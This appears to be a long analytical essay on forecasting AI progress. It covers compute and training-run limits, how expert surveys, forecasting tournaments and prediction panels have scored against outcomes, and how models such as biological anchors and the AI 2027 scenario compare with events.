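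Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Supply can still rise abruptly. The total computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

US restrictions on advanced chip sales to China matter more to forecasts for particular countries than to a forecast for the world frontier. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. That equals about 105,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly as much as the first Colossus had when it opened in August 2024. On this measure Huawei is a little over two years behind. A forecast for Chinese laboratories therefore needs its own rate of compute growth.

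### The longest useful training run

Laboratories have also increased training compute by training for longer. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that the raw computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55x a year from 2022 to 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4x a year. Multiplying the two gives the familiar figure of 5x a year for growth in training compute.

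Very long runs are wasteful because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose the model must be ready by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a logarithmic rate g. A run of length L then achieves an effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, g is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year.

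Faster research lowers the limit on how long a training run should last. If algorithms improved 10x a year, the best length would be only 4.6 months, because a long run would be obsolete before it finished.

But developers don't seem to make this calculation. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compared an earlier version of the model with about 95 past training runs and found that the runs used chips that were two and a half years old on average. Researchers who answered the author's questions said they rarely delayed a run to wait for better hardware. The longest run lasted six months, so a ceiling of about nine months remains plausible even though developers don't seem to follow the reasoning behind it. A laboratory that hits the ceiling can also add more chips instead of training for longer.

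### Combining three uncertain inputs

None of these limits comes with an agreed date, so a forecaster has to try several values. The following example estimates the growth of effective compute. Let c be the growth of compute, s the growth of staff and u the growth of AI uplift, all as natural logarithms of annual factors, and let r be the returns to research. With compute making up two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third, steady growth is

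pace = c + r × (⅔ × c + ⅓ × (s + u))

The formula uses the growth of uplift because a constant uplift speeds up progress only temporarily in the Jones equation. Staff grow 1.5x a year throughout.

In the middle case, compute grows 2.5x a year, returns are 1, and uplift doubles every year, roughly as it has since early 2025 by Kwa's estimate. Effective compute then grows 6.6x a year. The low value for compute growth, 1.5x a year, is about the long-run rate if spending stops growing, and the high value, 4x, is the recent rate at the leading laboratories. Each row below changes only the inputs named.

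| Input changed | Low, middle and high values | Pace at the low value | Pace at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 1.5x, 2.5x, 4x | 2.8x a year | 14.5x a year |
| Returns to research | 0.5, 1, 2 | 4.1x | 17.6x |
| Growth of AI uplift | 1x, 2x, 4x | 5.3x | 8.4x |
| All three | as above | 1.8x | 84x |

Compute affects the forecast pace most, changing it by a factor of 5.1 between compute's low and high values, because it counts in both training and research. Returns to research change the pace by a factor of 4.3, though their effect is slightly larger than compute's if compute and labour are weighted equally. Uplift changes the pace by a factor of only 1.6. If compute growth fell to 1.5x a year, uplift would have to grow about 26-fold every year to keep the middle pace.

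That last result depends on the formula. If returns are high enough for AI's contribution to be self-reinforcing, u rises with the pace of progress, so a forecaster can't set it independently.

### Why the inputs move together

Many simulations draw each input independently. Suppose each of the three inputs has a 25% chance of its low value, a 50% chance of its middle value and a 25% chance of its high value. If they are independent, all three are high in one of every 64 draws on average, and the middle 80% of results runs from 2.8x to 18x a year. If they always move together, all three are high in a quarter of draws, and the middle 80% runs from 1.8x to 84x a year.

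The inputs to a forecast are neither fully independent nor perfectly correlated, but there are strong reasons to expect them to rise and fall together. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for chips, and they are also more useful to the researchers who build the next ones. If models disappointed, investors would lend less, laboratories would buy fewer chips and hire fewer people, and the boost that AI gives researchers would stop growing. A simulation that samples each input independently ignores this link, so it treats a year with poor returns to research and record spending on chips as no less likely than a year in which both are poor.

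Errors in estimates of effort growth and returns to effort can cancel out. Suppose efficiency has grown 3x a year, but we don't know whether research effort grew 2x or 3x a year. The returns to effort are 1.6 in the first case and 1 in the second, but if effort continues to grow as it did, both cases give 3x a year. A simulation that draws the two numbers separately will sometimes pair returns of 1.6 with effort growth of 3x and give 5.7x, which is inconsistent with both cases.

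A forecaster can handle both problems by sampling values for the underlying causes first. They might sample how useful the next generation of models is, then make revenue, chip purchases and uplift all depend on that value. They might also sample how fast research effort grew in the past and calculate the returns to research from that.

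## How well have surveys and forecasting tournaments predicted progress?

The ranges that go into a simulation come from somebody's judgement, and so does the choice between a straight trend line and a steepening one. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect such judgements from many people and date them, so anyone can check them later. By late 2026, enough of these forecasts had come due to show that most participants had underestimated what AI systems would be able to do.

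### Collecting and scoring forecasts

Expert surveys collect forecasts from people who know the subject, such as published AI researchers, though few of them have practised forecasting. Superforecasters have a proven record on many kinds of questions. They earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament or by being highly accurate on a public forecasting site. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%.

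Such crowds generally forecast fairly well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Events mostly happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI systems can now make forecasts too. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

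The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025, so the superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

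The error is squared so that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Rounding down to zero gives 0.20, and hedging at 50% gives 0.25.

The two olympiad forecasts have similar Brier scores, although the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the other group did. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, differs more clearly, at 2.5 for the experts and 3.8 for the other group. With either score, we need many questions to show that forecasts were bad, because events with a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 tries.

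### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It drew responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, or 15% of those invited. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

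The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

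Nobody can yet score a forecast of 2047 for automating all tasks, but there are reasons to doubt it. Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of this gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability by given years implied 34 years. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain this gap of about 70 years between two nearly identical events. Most respondents had probably never worked out a date before the survey asked for one.

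Some narrower forecasts can already be checked. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. More than 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, and their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and OpenAI had published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

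The researchers also made cautious forecasts about automating their own work. They expected AI to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in 12 years (2035) and to research and write one in 19 (2042). Both dates already look late, because Anthropic's agents designed and ran all the experiments in a safety project in April 2026, though people had chosen the problem.

Researchers' opinions on whether AI would speed up research barely changed between 2016 and 2023. All three surveys included the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, and each time the median respondent thought it about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI was only 20%. Many respondents seem to have found the argument plausible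 without expecting progress to accelerate so quickly.

The 2023 survey also asked what past AI progress had depended on. Respondents thought that progress would have been reduced most if computing costs had fallen only half as far, and least if researcher effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. Their answers varied widely, and suspiciously many chose exactly 0% or 100%, so this is weak evidence about the relative importance of compute and labour.

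### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, avoided the problem of distant dates by paying professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and the best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025.

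| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On MATH, models made in one year the progress that forecasters had expected to take four. The forecast for video was close, and the forecasters expected slightly too much progress on altered images. The two large errors were both on benchmarks for language models, which had just begun to benefit from much larger training runs. A forecaster who expected faster progress on every benchmark would have been less accurate on altered images.

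### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The olympiad forecasts above come from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

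| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four events were not independent, because better language models drove all of them. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities as if the events were independent gives a one-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, but it is fairer to count the forecasts as one large mistake about language models than as four separate ones. The experts made the same mistake to a smaller degree.

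The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so their underestimates of AI progress did not reflect general pessimism about technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median did not clearly beat simple programs that extended the current trend. The programs had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, but the result is still a reason to doubt intuitive adjustments to a trend line. Accuracy on short-run questions was also unrelated to people's beliefs about long-run risks, so we can't use the results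 so far to judge whose view of 2100 to trust.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a way to follow the views of AI experts, superforecasters and the public over time. The rounds are frequent, so the first forecasts can soon be checked against outcomes.

In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. The small problem set makes this result less dramatic. A reader of that post pointed out that it had only 15 questions and that GPT-5.2 had solved five, so one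 more correct answer would add nearly seven percentage points.

In the April and May 2026 round, participants forecast METR's time horizon, this time at 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting value of 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

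The panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours was almost exactly what the old trend predicted. Starting at 1.5 hours in April and doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. Doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 7.5 hours. METR's estimates already pointed to a faster trend than the old one when the panel made its forecasts. Todd, who took part in the panel, forecast 6 hours and in October considered that on track.

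The panel's next forecast was even more cautious, with the median expert giving 2030 as the year by which a model would have even odds of reaching an 8-hour horizon at 80% reliability. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes less than one and a quarter doublings, so if both medians were right, the horizon would double only about once every two to three years after 2026. That would be a sharp slowdown. An expert could defend this forecast by arguing that gains from reinforcement learning or chips will run out, but perhaps not everyone who made it realised that it implied a slowdown.

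Superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than experts on some of these questions, whereas in 2022 they expected slower progress. Their median forecast for the 8-hour horizon was 2028. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as an affordable system that beats nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

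Asking people to predict the opinions of other panellists has already caused one error. An early question asked what percentage of the panel would describe progress at the end of 2030 as "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) objected that the expected share of panellists choosing "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" and most of the rest "slow" would answer 23% while thinking that a rapid scenario has no chance. The institute corrected its report.

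### A direct question about research pace

In most of these exercises, participants predicted what AI would be able to do by some date. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how fast progress would go. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration sustained for two years. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

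Effective compute here means how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. Because pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from later training, METR counted two models as equally capable if a hypothetical panel of experts would judge them so by comparing their economic value.

A threefold acceleration is much harder to achieve than it may sound, because it cubes the annual growth factor. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 12x a year, 4x from training compute and 3x from algorithmic efficiency. Over six years, it grew by a factor of about 3 million. To grow by the same factor in two years, effective compute would have to increase 1,728x a year. If training compute still grew 4x a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 432x a year.

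METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before, but this figure is not directly comparable to the threefold mark. The assessment covered one company instead of the whole frontier, used benchmark scores instead of effective compute, and took March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline instead of 2018 to 2024.

Anthropic's scores have been rising by about 29 points a year, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of training compute is associated with a rise of about 6.5 points. By this rough conversion, effective compute at Anthropic is growing about 87x a year, which is 1.8 times as fast as 12x a year on a logarithmic scale. Reaching the threefold mark would require a rise of about 48 points a year. In the last two-year period that counts, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028, the scores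 would have to rise by nearly 100 points, four times the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

So the event had not happened by December 2026 and would require a further acceleration. Whether 8% or 20% was too low depends on whether the pace stays at double or keeps rising. Forecasters should also be careful to specify which quantity they expect to triple. Cotra estimates that, for AI to double the overall pace at Anthropic, it must make the discovery of better methods about two to three times as fast, and may by now have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten.

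Participants in the pilot also estimated how certain findings would change their forecasts. If AI systems outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their median from 8% to 18%, while the experts would stay at about 20%. Results on day-long tasks would change neither group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks. With so few people, one or two different answers could shift these medians a lot.

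Even then, the two groups disagreed about the consequences. The experts gave more than an 18% chance to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Most of the experts thought such an acceleration would mean human-level AI and enormous change, while many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder that change.

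### Individuals who changed their minds

Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research pace appeared earlier, has both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. Instead, the time horizon doubled about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. METR later measured a time horizon of just under 5 hours even for Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of the year. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a speedup of about 1.7x. They had not expected this either, and all of them now think that AI able to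 replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Todd explains a similar mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

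Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he expected it by 2030, mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this change and several others that followed METR's assessment.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimates of returns to research above, has long argued that human-level AI is decades away. In a debate that Patel hosted on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which was then about two years away. His median is still much later than most people in the debate over AI timelines now expect, but he treats a near-term intelligence explosion as a real possibility.

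None of these long-range dates can be checked yet, but the direction in which they change is informative. A forecaster who uses all the evidence should not be able to guess whether their next revision will be earlier or later, because any change they expect should already be in today's forecast. When dates from surveys and individuals keep moving earlier, the forecasters were probably underrating evidence they already had. Several people moved their dates at once in November 2026, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they were all reacting to the same few events.

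### Benchmark scores and wider effects

People can forecast test scores well and still misjudge what AI will do to the world. A survey by the AI Digest, a website, covered both. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people, mostly with a few years' experience in AI or none, predicted where things would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

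| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
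| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group predicted benchmark results much more accurately than the 2022 tournament did. It had to forecast only a year ahead, and its members were unusually confident about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but they were no more accurate than those who expected this later. People can expect fast benchmark progress without expecting human-level AI soon. Erdil, for example, doubts that the benchmarks measure much of what AI still needs to reach human level.

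Forecasts of AI's wider effects erred in both directions. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, even though most people would have called the forecasters AI enthusiasts. Revenue forecasts were too low again in 2026, when superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by December and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Public concern rose far less than expected. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk to "high" during 2025, which it did. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

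Forecasters have tended to overestimate AI's effects when those effects depend on other people changing their behaviour, such as employers reorganising work or voters starting to worry. Sales of AI depended less on such changes, since a company can buy a subscription quickly. The common saying that people overestimate AI's effects and underestimate its test scores is therefore only partly true.

Overestimates of progress have come more from prominent people in the industry. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and counted four as missed. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so this result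 is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Some of the misses were also close. The fourth was Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, and by May 2026 it was writing more than 80% at his own company. That fits Todd's rule of thumb, which is to expect what company leaders promise within six months to take six to eighteen.

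## How well have models and scenarios of AI research predicted progress?

Survey respondents rarely explain how they arrived at a date. People who build models of AI research have to write down their assumptions, so others can check them years before the predicted date. Several models are now old enough to check this way.

### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains step by step, starts from how much computation the human brain does. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network of similar power, reduced that amount over time to allow for better algorithms, and projected when someone could afford it. The median forecast was 2050.

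Cotra combined several comparisons with biology, called anchors. One of the lowest was based on the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood. For this anchor, Cotra put the requirement in 2020 at about 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times what GPT-3 had used. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve it every 3.5 years, up to a total reduction of about 100-fold.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, judges that the report's premises were impressively correct but that its forecast of transformative AI is twenty years later than the blog's author now expects. The most damaging error was the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the compute requirement would halve every 3.5 years, which means efficiency grows only 1.2x a year, while the standard estimate is 3x. At Cotra's rate, the requirement for this anchor would have fallen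 to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by 2026, six times as much as the largest training run Epoch AI lists. At 3x a year, it would have been about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which that run exceeds 36-fold.

With the corrected, faster rate, companies could have afforded transformative AI by 2025, even if the savings had stopped at 100-fold. It did not arrive, so the starting point of 10^28 FLOP was probably too low. Cotra's higher anchors allowed for the possibility that more compute was needed, so the combined forecast was much later.

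Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved the median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The reasons were surprisingly fast progress, the possibility of training AI on short tasks, and a lower bar for calling AI transformative. The part of the change due to the lower bar does not reflect the pace of research. Oddly, the new probabilities also rise by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only one point a year over the following decade. They imply that if transformative AI has not arrived by 2040, it has just a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years.

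### Research as a list of tasks

In Cotra's model, algorithms improved at the same rate whether or not AI could help with research. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added AI's contribution to research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) summarises it. Davidson still used the comparison with the brain to estimate how much effective compute full automation needs, but divided software and hardware research into many tasks. AI automates 20% of the tasks at one level of effective compute and the rest gradually as effective compute grows. The share of tasks automated, together with compute for experiments and for running AI workers, determines research effort. A version of the Jones equation converts that effort into algorithmic efficiency, and higher efficiency lets AI automate more tasks.

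If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does its share in negligible time, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up. Automating 20% of the tasks gives 1.25x, half gives 2x, and 90% gives 10x. Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks, so the forecast depends heavily on how much more effective compute those tasks need than the early ones. If effective compute grows 12x a year without help from AI, a 100-fold gap takes 1.9 years to cross and a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.7 years.

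With Davidson's settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. Compute and algorithms both grew faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that uses the same approach to automation, gives 2034 with its median settings. The structure of Davidson's model is hard to test without records of which research tasks AI has taken over and when. Anthropic published such figures only in 2026.

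### The AI 2027 scenario

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The praise is generous, and the blog's author, Scott Alexander, is an interested party because he helped write the sequel, *AI 2027*.

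The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes how a fictional company automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed. Slower progress than in the story would therefore not prove them wrong, though it would be evidence about how far off their medians were.

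The numbers for the final year come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It starts from a superhuman coder, a system with which a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each coding 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that a company would have such a system in March 2027 and forecasts what would follow if training compute stopped growing.

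The progress multiplier is the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without AI that equal one week with it.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to next milestone with humans only | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher (matches the best human, but faster and in many copies) | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best human) | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
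| Superintelligence (the same for every cognitive task) | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

To get the first multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next, so they put the overall speed-up at 5x. The 25x figure came mostly from surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

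They considered four cases in estimating the four years between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher. They gave a 15% chance that the coder would already be good enough at research. They gave a 25% chance that it would need new training tasks that used no more compute than before, which people could develop in about two years, and a 30% chance that the new tasks would need much more compute, which would take about five years. They gave the remaining 30% to an unsolved scientific problem, which would also take about five years. They cited game-playing AI as a precedent for this last case, because it had overcome such obstacles within a decade.

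A simulation then raised the multiplier gradually between milestones. If it grows by a constant factor over each equal part of the gap, the calendar time is

T / m₁ × (1 − m₁ / m₂) / ln(m₂ / m₁)

where T is the time humans would need alone, and m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the two ends. The 4 years shrink to 4.8 months, the 19 years to 3.6 and the 95 years to 1.9, so 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. The actual simulation, which drew from wide ranges, gave a median of about a year.

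Those ranges reflect great uncertainty. The 80% interval for the last gap ran from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged relying heavily on intuition, and nobody can check a multiplier of 250 in advance.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the date for the superhuman coder. One of its methods extrapolated METR's time horizon and allowed for each doubling to take less time than the last. This assumption can affect the forecast more than the data do. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a 15-minute horizon grows to a month of work in 31 months, and a one-minute horizon does so in 38. With a constant five-month doubling time, they would take 47 and 67 months. With the shrinking doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length.

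An outside critic complained that this feature largely determined the median and that readers could easily miss it. Lifland agreed that it should have been more prominent in the forecast. The forecasters paid the critic $500 for finding several mistakes, but said these did not overturn their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

### How the scenario compares with events

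*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured how fast events unfolded compared with the AI 2027 scenario. For example, the scenario has AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after its publication. OpenAI took about six months to get there, a third of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
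| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to roughly 75% in July 2026 with more data. The result depends on the averaging method. In the February grading, averaging over categories gave 58 to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

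The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published curve because it is the one readers saw.

In Naam's harsher comparison, the task lengths in the original scenario at 80% reliability were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. The faulty graph may explain some of this gap, but an error of that size in the pace could not explain a hundredfold difference after a year and a half. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference between benchmark tasks and ordinary work.

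The scenario was more accurate about the general course of events. As in the scenario, coding agents became useful in 2025 while personal assistants that book trips or order food struggled to find users, and coding automation took off in early 2026. But the scenario also has China merging its AI companies' efforts by the summer of 2026, which did not happen.

The scenario's most important miss was on uplift, which drives the speed-up in everything else. In the February grading, uplift was only about 17% of the prediction, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. A scenario can match events on revenue and data centres even if its central mechanism is wrong.

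METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 implied, by Lifland and colleagues' calculation, that AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. Within nine months, this speedup had gone from furthest behind the scenario's schedule to ahead of it. Part of that change reflects a switch from the forecasters' own estimates to METR's, neither of which is a direct measurement.

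### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the AI 2027 forecasts with a single simulation. Its first stage is the automation of coding. The time horizon grows with effective compute rather than calendar time, so growth slows if chips run short and speeds up if AI accelerates research. This stage ends with an automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. AI's research taste then improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, after which AI does all the research itself.

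With Lifland's median settings, the new model put a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old one had put it in January 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five years:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
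| Compute for experiments as a separate input | 1 year |

The two-year item largely corrected mistakes. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled research output, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, whereas in the Jones equation the faster growth fades. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way.

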